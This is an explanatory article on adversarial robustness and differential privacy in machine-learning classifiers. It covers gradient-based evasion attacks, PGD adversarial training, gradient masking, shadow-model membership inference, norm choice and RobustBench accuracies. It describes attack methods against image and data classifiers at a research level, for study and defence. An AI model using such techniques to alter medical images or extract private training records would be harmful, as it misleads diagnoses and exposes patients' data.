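# Differential privacy and adversarial robustness in machine learning: how each is defined, and how they conflict

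## Background: classifiers, distances and two kinds of attacker

Adversarial robustness and differential privacy are mathematical properties that machine learning researchers use to define "secure" and "private" precisely. A trained model is adversarially robust if its answer stays the same when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input. Differential privacy is instead a property of the training procedure, which has it if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. Both definitions depend on a distance, between inputs for robustness and between datasets for differential privacy. The two properties can also conflict. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reported that the robustness training methods then in use seemed to increase the privacy risk to people in the training data, and that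 it was unclear whether the conflict was fundamental.

### Classifiers and training

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose a hospital screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes can do to the back of the eye. A computer represents each photograph as a list of numbers, often between 0 and 1, that give the brightness of each pixel (one number per pixel, or three in colour). The hospital's classifier takes that list and returns "disease" or "healthy". A typical classifier computes a confidence for every label, with the confidences adding up to 1, and returns the label with the highest confidence.

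The classifier's output depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Neural networks have a great many parameters, and one network examined in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had about a billion. To set them, the developers collect scans that doctors have labelled and choose a loss function, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low confidence. They then reduce the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves each parameter against its slope, which lowers the loss if the steps are small enough. For example, with a single parameter θ and the loss (θ − 3)², the slope at θ = 1 is −4. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope takes θ to 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56.

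Training repeats this step many times, usually by stochastic gradient descent. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2019) describes the method as a loop that draws a batch of training examples, computes their average loss and average gradient, and changes the parameters by a multiple of that gradient. Each scan in the batch contributes its own gradient to the average, which is how information about a particular patient gets into the parameters.

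Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the finished classifier labels correctly. Test accuracy is the same share on examples that the developers kept out of training, and it better indicates how the classifier will do on new patients. The gap between the two can be small. In the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, one network for handwritten digits mislabeled none of its training examples and 1.64% of its test examples. The gap was much larger in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which used a commercial Google service to train a classifier on 10,000 shoppers' records to sort shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. The classifier was right on 99.9% of the training records and 65.9% of new ones. A model that does markedly better on its training examples than on new ones from the same population is overfitted.

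### An attacker who alters the input

Test accuracy is an average over inputs that nobody has tampered with. But someone at a clinic who would profit from a diagnosis of disease might edit a retinal photograph before the hospital's classifier receives it. Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, described the incentives for fraud in American medical billing and approval as a reason to expect such attacks. They attacked classifiers from three clinical domains and succeeded both with full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) and without access to its parameters (a black-box attack). In the experiments in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), altered inputs changed the diagnosis for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images.

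The attacker also uses gradient descent, but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to raise the loss, rather than adjusting the parameters to lower it. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they later posted online, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) limited how far the altered input could lie from the original. Each step of their algorithm makes the classifier's score more favourable to the attacker, then pulls the input back to that limit if it has gone too far. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. For every image they tried, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original by eye, and they named these altered images "adversarial examples".

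Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of digits, a person could hardly read them, yet about half still received the correct label. Adversarial changes of around 0.06 on the same scale reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, so developers who test a classifier on noisy images learn little about what an attacker could do.

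The attacker may not need the hospital's model. Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who collects similar data, trains a substitute model on it and attacks the substitute. Such attacks can work because adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. Among six digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues compared, examples made for one model produced error rates of 2% to 87.1% on the others.

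### An attacker who studies the finished model

The other attacker leaves the inputs unchanged. She already has a copy of a patient's scan and wants to know whether the hospital trained its model on it. This attack, called membership inference, can reveal private information even though she learns nothing new about the scan itself. For example, if the hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, finding out that a patient's scan was in the training data reveals that he has the disease.

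Strobel and Shokri describe the attack as a game with two possible worlds. In one, the developers trained the model with the patient's record; in the other, they trained it on the same data without that record. The attacker examines the model and guesses which world she is in. She relies mainly on the tendency of models to be more accurate and more confident on examples from their training set. In the simplest attack, she sets a confidence threshold and labels every record above it a member of the training set. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, note that this comes close to the accuracy of more elaborate methods.

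Shokri and colleagues used one of the elaborate methods. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target on data of the same kind, so that they knew exactly which records each shadow model had learned from. They recorded the shadow models' confidences on members and on non-members, and trained a further classifier to tell the two apart. Finally they applied that classifier to the confidences of the real target. Half of the records in their tests were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Precision is the share of the records declared members that really were. These are some of their results against models that Google's service had trained:

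| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases, 20 classes | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Texas hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

The attack does no better than random guessing when the model performs equally well on training records and new ones. But overfitting is only part of the explanation for leakage. The hospital model has a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than the 20-class purchase model, yet it leaks more. On the 100-class purchase task, a model from Amazon's service was more overfitted than Google's but leaked less. Shokri and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the number of classes and the structure of the model. The attack also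 works without real data for the shadow models. With records synthesised by querying the target, its precision on the 100-class task was 89.6%, though it found only about half of the members.

In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a record she already holds was in the training data. In model inversion, she tries to reconstruct what training inputs look like. In poisoning, she alters the data before training, which changes the resulting model.

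### Origins of the two fields

Differential privacy is the older of the two ideas and was developed for statistical databases. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) showed how much random noise a data holder must add to an answer to hide any one person's contribution. The paper called this property "ε-indistinguishability". The present name appears in a second paper from that year, Dwork's *Differential Privacy*.

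The modern study of adversarial examples began in 2013 with papers by Szegedy and colleagues and by Biggio and colleagues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation, which seems fair for nearly invisible changes to the inputs of deep networks. But spammers were rewording their messages to get past learned filters long before that, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces the research back to that contest. Biggio and colleagues also cite earlier attacks on linear classifiers.

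Membership inference has a precursor in genetics, where Homer and colleagues worked out how to detect one person's genome in published summary statistics. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) credits Shokri and colleagues with the first membership inference attack on a machine learning model. Shokri and colleagues also pointed out that differentially private training defends against the attack but may seriously reduce accuracy.

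### Four ways to measure a change

To call a change "small" one needs a way of measuring it. Suppose an input consists of the three numbers (10, 20, 30) and an attacker turns it into (13, 16, 30). The change is (3, −4, 0). Researchers measure it with one of the Lp norms, of which four matter here:

- L0 counts the entries that changed: 2.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- L2 is ordinary length, as in Pythagoras' theorem: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
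- L-infinity is the largest single change: 4.

(Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count as it was, but the name has stuck.)

The four distances can rank two changes to an image differently. In a digit image of 784 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L1 of 78.4, an L2 of 2.8 and an L-infinity of 0.1. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in all four. The brightening is therefore ten times smaller than the single-pixel change in L-infinity but nearly three times larger in L2. Some papers also rescale the distances. The distortions of about 0.06 in the digit experiments above are L2 lengths divided by √784, which is 28, so the unscaled length is about 1.7.

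The choice of norm is therefore an assumption about the attacker. Biggio and colleagues wrote that the distance should reflect the effort needed to alter a sample, and that the right choice depends on the application. A spammer, for example, can change only a limited number of words before the message loses its meaning, which is an L0 limit. Privacy research also uses norms, to measure how much one person's record can change a computed quantity.

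### Why a demand needs a definition

Nobody can test or prove that a hospital's classifier is "secure" or "keeps patients' data private" until someone has defined what would count as a failure. Ordinary testing is of limited help because, as Papernot points out, machine learning aims for good performance on average, while security aims for good performance in the worst case. Even if ten attacks fail, an eleventh may succeed. A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, but only after a definition has specified that kind. According to Dwork, a definition of privacy has to specify what constitutes a failure, what power the adversary has, and what she knows from other sources. Biggio and colleagues similarly describe an attacker who manipulates inputs by her goal, knowledge and capability.

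A system can satisfy a definition of robustness or privacy and still be useless. For example, a classifier that answers "healthy" to every photograph is worthless for screening, even though no alteration can change its answer and its answers reveal nothing about any patient. Dwork makes the same point about a database that releases only random noise. Researchers therefore report accuracy alongside any measure of robustness or privacy.

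A definition of privacy can also fail by ignoring what an adversary might infer from knowing the underlying distribution. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, recall an earlier proposal with this flaw, which measured privacy by the amount of noise added to each value. Suppose the data holder adds a random number between −50 and 50 to each patient's age. If the published figure is −45, anyone who knows that ages are never negative can infer that the patient is at most five years old.

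By 2019, Papernot could name differential privacy as the formal requirement for privacy in machine learning, but he had no equivalent for security. He listed formalising security policies as an open problem and presented the Lp norm, as applied to images, as a "toy security policy".

### Notation

From here on, r is the radius, meaning the largest perturbation that the attacker may make in a stated norm, and ε is the bound on privacy loss in differential privacy. Many researchers on robustness write ε for the radius, and Szegedy and colleagues use r for the perturbation itself and ε for its limit. Confusing the two quantities can lead to serious mistakes, because a larger r means a stronger robustness guarantee, while a larger ε means a weaker privacy guarantee. The abbreviation "MIA" is also ambiguous, since some authors use it for membership inference and others for model inversion.

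## Robustness defined by a norm

Most research on adversarial robustness fixes a norm and a radius r, then measures how often an attacker can make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing an input by at most r in that norm. The inputs within distance r of an input x form the ball of radius r around x.

### Robust error

Let x be an input, y its correct label and f the classifier. The robust error of f is

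R(f) = E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the maximum is 1 unless the classifier answers correctly for every perturbation δ in the ball. E is the average of this maximum over the population of inputs and labels.

The attacker can leave the input unchanged (δ = 0), so the robust error is never lower than the ordinary error, and it never decreases as r grows. A classifier that answers "healthy" to every photograph is unaffected by perturbations, but if half the patients are ill, its robust error is still one half, because the error is measured against the correct labels. The formula takes the worst case over perturbations but an average over inputs, so a low robust error does not guarantee a correct answer for any particular patient.

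The formula also assumes that no perturbation within the radius changes the correct answer, since it applies the original input's label y to every x + δ. This is false for a large enough radius. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. They intended the permitted set to capture which images look alike to people. Whether commonly used radii achieve this is an empirical question about human judgement.

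### The linear case

For a linear classifier one can write down the worst perturbation exactly. The classifier multiplies each entry of the input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b to get the score w·x + b, and answers "disease" if the score is positive. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The largest change the attacker can achieve is r‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w, defined as the largest value of w·v over all v of norm at most 1. The dual norm depends on the attacker's norm:

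- With an L-infinity limit, the attacker moves every entry by r in the direction of its weight's sign. The score changes by r times the sum of the weights' sizes, so the dual norm is L1.
- With an L2 limit, she moves the input in the direction of w itself. The score changes by r times the length of w, so the dual norm is L2.
- With an L1 limit, she spends everything on the entry with the largest weight. The score changes by r times the size of that weight, so the dual norm is L-infinity.

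If we ignore the limits on pixel values, a correctly classified input is safe when its score is further from zero than r‖w‖\*.

For example, a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight is 0.01. The weights add up to 30.72, and their L2 length is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.554. An L-infinity attacker with r = 8/255 (computers usually store brightness in 255 steps, and this is eight of them) can change the score by 30.72 × 8/255, or about 0.96. An L2 attacker with r = 0.5 can change it by 0.554 × 0.5, or about 0.28. An image with a score of 0.5 is therefore vulnerable to the L-infinity attacker but safe from the L2 attacker.

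The same example shows why random noise does so little harm. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.017. The attacker moves the score 55 times as far with changes of the same size because she chooses each one to push it in the same direction.

If the classifier instead has a single weight of 1 and 3,071 weights of 0, the order reverses. The L-infinity attacker can change the score by only 0.03, and the L2 attacker by 0.5. So neither attacker is stronger in general, and a classifier that relies on many pixels has different weaknesses from one that relies on a few.

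### Why the choice of norm matters

The reversal occurs because each ball contains perturbations that lie outside the other, so robustness in one of these norms does not imply robustness in the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, the L-infinity limit, gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5, half its range, stays within the L2 limit but is about sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

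Experiments confirmed this in neural networks. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network to resist L-infinity perturbations of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. The network classified 92.0% of unaltered images correctly and 71.0% under the attack it had trained for, but only 16.4% under L1 attacks of radius 2000/255, or about 7.84, which is enough to move seven colour values from one end of their range to the other. A network trained against the L1 attack scored 66.2% under that attack and 53.4% under the L-infinity attack.

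Training against both attacks helped. The better of the two methods, which trains on whichever attack does more damage to each image, reached 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either norm for each image. But an attacker can also combine different kinds of change. Another network, trained against L-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts, reached 65.7% when the attacker had to choose between them and 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each.

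Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks. They used an artificial task from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which is also +1 or −1 and usually equals the label, and many weak features. Each weak feature varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean shifted from zero towards the label by a tiny amount η. An attacker with an L-infinity radius of 2η can reverse this shift in every weak feature but cannot flip the strong one. An L1 radius of 2 is enough to flip the strong feature but far too small to reverse the shifts in the weak ones.

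The classifier cannot distinguish an input with label +1 after the L-infinity attack from an input with label −1 after the L1 attack, because in both the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. Classifying more of one correctly means misclassifying more of the other, so the classifier's average accuracy under the two attacks is at most 50%. Real images need not have this structure, and the network trained against both norms did far better than chance. The proof shows only that better training cannot always remove the conflict.

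### Adversarial training

For a neural network there is no simple formula for the worst perturbation, so attackers search for it with the gradient. The fast gradient sign method treats the network as if it were linear near x. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which plays the role of w, and moves every pixel by r in the direction of the gradient's sign. But a network is only roughly linear, and the gradient at x may be a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

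x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here L is the loss, θ the parameters, α the step size, and Π the projection, which returns any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. The word "descent" in the method's name is misleading, since the attacker increases the loss. The attacker uses the sign of the gradient because it gives the steepest direction under an L-infinity limit, as in the linear case. For an L2 limit, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead.

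Mądry and colleagues made this attack part of training. Their goal was to find the parameters that minimise E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]. This is the robust error with the loss in place of the count of mistakes, because a count changes in jumps and has no useful slope. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images and move each one to a random point in its ball.
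2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Return any value that is now more than r from its original to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered images with their original labels, and update the parameters.

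The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 out of 255 and the random start moves it to 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Each parameter update needs seven extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly eight times the usual work.

PGD could have stopped at a low peak, since the loss has many separate peaks within each ball. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images per dataset and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but had similar heights. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also cited Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite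 hold for their networks, but the loss fell steadily in practice.

Adversarial training also needs larger networks. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained with PGD. One-step training takes less computation, but when the radius was large, it produced networks that resisted the one-step attack and had no resistance to PGD.

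### Measuring robustness

The robust error takes a maximum over infinitely many perturbations, and an attack tries only some of them. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This can only overstate the true figure. These are some of the results of Mądry and colleagues for their CIFAR-10 network at an L-infinity radius of 8/255:

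| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step, using the network's own gradients | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, own gradients | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, own gradients | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated this network's robustness by at least ten points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, later listed the network at 44.04%. AutoAttack is an ensemble of four gradient-based and black-box attacks that needs no tuning for each model.

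Seemingly minor details of an attack, such as how often it restarts from a new random point, can affect the measured accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) said that Tramèr and Boneh had not mentioned restarts, and suggested that their accuracies might fall if restarts were used. Tramèr and Boneh's paper does report using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise to the input is one way to obtain a proof that covers every attack within a radius.

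### Gradient masking

A model can also score well because the attack misses adversarial examples that exist nearby. This happens in gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to an attacker. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to a classifier. A tiny change to a pixel now almost never affects the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But the classifier may be no more robust than before, since moving a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its rounded value from 0 to 1.

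In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted by a leading conference that year. Seven depended on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially with attacks designed to get around the masking. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and one of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

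Attacks that do not need the model's gradients can expose masking. A transferred attack uses a substitute model whose gradients are informative, and a gradient-free attack relies only on the target's answers to chosen inputs. An attacker who can see the whole model can do anything that an outsider can, so if the outsider's attack works better, the gradient-based attack must be failing. The table above has the healthy pattern, with transferred attacks doing less damage than direct ones. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs:

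- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- Random sampling within the ball finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A much larger radius does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack without any limit on the radius still fails on some inputs.

Credible accuracy figures fall as the radius grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network design with PGD training scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10% expected from guessing. Mądry and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper had claimed 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, which cannot be right, because an attacker with that radius can turn every image grey. That paper had tested only the one-step attack.

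Adversarial training can also produce gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on MNIST against L-infinity perturbations of 0.3 and then attacked it with L2 perturbations of up to 2. Its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under a gradient-free attack. The network had learned filters that ignore a pixel until its value passes a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. Most pixels in a digit image are 0, and an L-infinity attacker cannot raise them past the threshold. An L2 attacker can raise a few of them well past it, but the filters' gradient at 0 is zero, so it gives PGD no information about which pixels to change. The network's apparent robustness to L2 attacks was therefore false, although it was robust to the L-infinity attack it had trained on. Networks that they trained on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together learned similar thresholds, and the better one reached only 52.4%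 accuracy once they included gradient-free attacks.

Some testing tools now run such checks routinely. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, screens models for masking by comparing white-box with black-box results before the main evaluation. But even a standard test such as AutoAttack can miss some adversarial examples. For several leaderboard entries in late 2020, RobustBench listed the accuracy from the original paper because that paper's attack was slightly stronger.

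### Current robust accuracies

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed. The table gives the most robust model in each category, with accuracies under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
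|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four models date from 2024, as does the leaderboard's newest entry, so better ones may exist elsewhere. CIFAR-10 results have improved substantially since late 2020, when the best L-infinity result on RobustBench was 65.87%, the best L2 result was 80.53%, and a network with ordinary training scored 0% in both norms. The best L-infinity model still misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, either as they are or after a change of at most eight brightness levels per value. The ImageNet figure looks high for a task with 1,000 classes partly because the radius is half as large. High robust accuracy does not mean that a model sorts images as people do, according to *Adversarial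 robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improves accuracy when training data are scarce, especially on MNIST, perhaps because the altered images provide extra examples of each class. The benefit shrank as they added data, and with the full datasets the robust models were less accurate than ordinary ones.

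They argued that the loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, and proved it for their artificial task. If the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an L-infinity attack of radius 2η. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time without an attack, because averaging cancels most of the random variation. But an attacker with a radius of 0.06 can reverse all the weak features, and the classifier's accuracy then falls below 1%.

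No classifier can combine the two advantages. The strong feature contradicts the label in 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes mistakes on only 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least four fifths of these contradictory inputs right by following the weak features. The attacker can make the other 95% of inputs look contradictory by reversing their weak features. The classifier still follows the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases, which now makes it wrong. It gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error is e, its robust accuracy is at most e × p/(1 − p). More training data would not help, since the limit comes from the task itself.

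It is less clear whether real images are like this. People seem to recognise everyday objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny perturbations, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They added that even if an ideal classifier exists, current models may get part of their accuracy from such features and would lose that part under adversarial training. The proof therefore shows how robustness can reduce accuracy, but does not establish how large the reduction must be for photographs.

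Later work has reduced the loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. According to Bunzel, robust ImageNet models from 2019 were on average 25.0 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model of the time, and for those from 2024 the gap was 13.7 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap fell from 12.4 to 8.1 points over the same years. The smallest gap in that category was 4.27 points, for a hybrid that mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier.

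These comparisons overstate how much accuracy is lost to robustness itself, because the best ordinary models often have different and stronger designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average accuracy gap was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 8.52 on ImageNet at 4/255. At an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average gap was only 3.50 points, and the most robust model was 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. However, that counterpart was a smaller network of a related design, because no one had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact design. About half of the matched comparisons rely on such substitutes. None of the ImageNet comparisons do, and one of the 30 robust models there was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

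## Where the norm and human judgement disagree

Robust error always uses the original label, so if a change within radius r turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, a classifier that still answers "3" counts as correct. A classifier can therefore reach high robust accuracy by ignoring changes that people would consider decisive.

### Too sensitive or too insensitive

The labelling oracle O assigns the correct label to any input, or "no label" if the input shows nothing recognisable. In practice it stands for the agreed judgement of human labellers. Suppose a classifier f labels x correctly, and an attacker changes x into x′ within distance r. The attacker can succeed in two ways:

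- In a perturbation-based adversarial example, f(x′) differs from f(x) although O(x′) = O(x). The classifier is too sensitive.
- In an invariance-based adversarial example, f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) is a different label from O(x). The classifier is not sensitive enough.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, with no limit on the distance from the original image. They built a network that can run backwards, so that its internal values determine the image exactly. They combined the values that affect the label from one ImageNet photograph with the remaining values from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. They also used a gradient search to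 find the same failure in a standard network.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues added the limit r in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Without it, the definition is too easy to satisfy if only the final label matters. An attacker starting from an 8 could substitute an unrelated digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8.

The extreme case is the classifier that labels every photograph "healthy". It has no perturbation-based adversarial examples, but any change that turns a healthy retina into a diseased one is an invariance-based example. The problem is obvious in this case because the classifier's accuracy is poor.

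A less obvious case is a digit classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before a network processes the image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses it as a worst case. Nearly all pixels in MNIST are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding barely reduces accuracy, and L-infinity changes of less than about 0.5 rarely affect the rounded image. The classifier is therefore very robust by the usual measure. But if an attacker takes a 1 and draws the missing strokes of a 4 in grey, at a brightness of 0.49, people read the result as a 4. The classifier still outputs "1" because rounding deletes the grey strokes.

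Even near-perfect test accuracy does not rule out either weakness. In another example from the 2019 paper, a classifier has to determine which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, an input lies on. It measures the input's length but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it is almost always right on random test points. A typical point on the inner sphere has a length of about 0.14 in the ten ignored coordinates. If an attacker increases this to about 0.84, the point moves to the outer sphere but the classifier's output stays the same. Points on the outer sphere have the opposite weakness, because an attacker can shrink the measured coordinates and enlarge the ignored ones, which changes the classifier's answer while keeping the point on the outer sphere. A tester using only perturbation-based attacks would find nothing wrong on the inner sphere.

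### Why no radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. Otherwise the distance is misaligned.

Lp norms do not match human judgements of how similar two photographs are. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) altered an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. One version is almost indistinguishable from the original and is at an L2 distance of 24.3 from it. In the other, a strawberry has replaced the ball, but the distance is smaller, at 23.2. Jacobsen and colleagues concede that the label of this second version is debatable, since the picture contains two objects. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, while random noise with the same L2 norm left the bird clearly recognisable.

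Misalignment means that no choice of radius excludes both kinds of adversarial example. Let x₂ be the input closest to x that has a different label, and call its distance r\*. If the distance is misaligned at x, some input x₁ has the same label as x but lies at least as far away as x₂. There are two cases:

1. If r is at least r\*, the ball around x contains x₂. A classifier that is right about x and gives one answer throughout the ball must give x₂ the label of x, which is wrong. So x₂ is an invariance-based adversarial example.
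2. If r is smaller than r\*, the ball does not contain x₁. A classifier can satisfy the robustness requirement at x and still misclassify x₁, which would then be a perturbation-based example just beyond the limit.

If the classifier must give the same label to every image within a radius of 23.2 or more around the tennis ball photograph, it has to label the strawberry a tennis ball. Any smaller radius leaves the classifier unprotected against the nearly invisible change.

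Too large a radius is a more serious problem than too small a radius, because it makes an error certain, whereas with too small a radius the classifier may still be right about x₁. The safe radius also varies between inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so one radius for a whole dataset may be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

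Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfectly aligned distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, one can store one labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, the nearest example always has the correct label, so this classifier never makes a mistake. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define an aligned distance that is 0 between two images if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

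Alignment is a very strict condition, however. It requires any two 8s, no matter how differently written, to be closer together than an 8 and a 3. A developer needs much less, just a distance measure and a radius within which no change to a realistic input changes its label, and the proof does not rule this out.

### Changing digits within the radius

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the radii commonly used on MNIST meet this weaker condition. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved strong robustness, and many considered the problem almost solved there.

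Their automated attack starts from a test image, say an 8, and searches the training images of other digits for the closest match. It may rotate each candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it by up to 20% or resize it by up to 50%, since such small changes should not alter which digit it is. For the L0 attack, it then marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range and groups them into clusters. It tries changing different combinations of clusters and uses a generative model to estimate which result most resembles the new digit. This removes unnecessary changes, and successful examples altered 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. The simpler L-infinity attack moves every pixel as far towards the matching image as the limit allows.

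The researchers made 100 images with each automated attack. One of them also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a label other than the original. The label changed in the following share of cases:

| Attack | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
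| L0 | 55% | – |
| L-infinity, r = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, r = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

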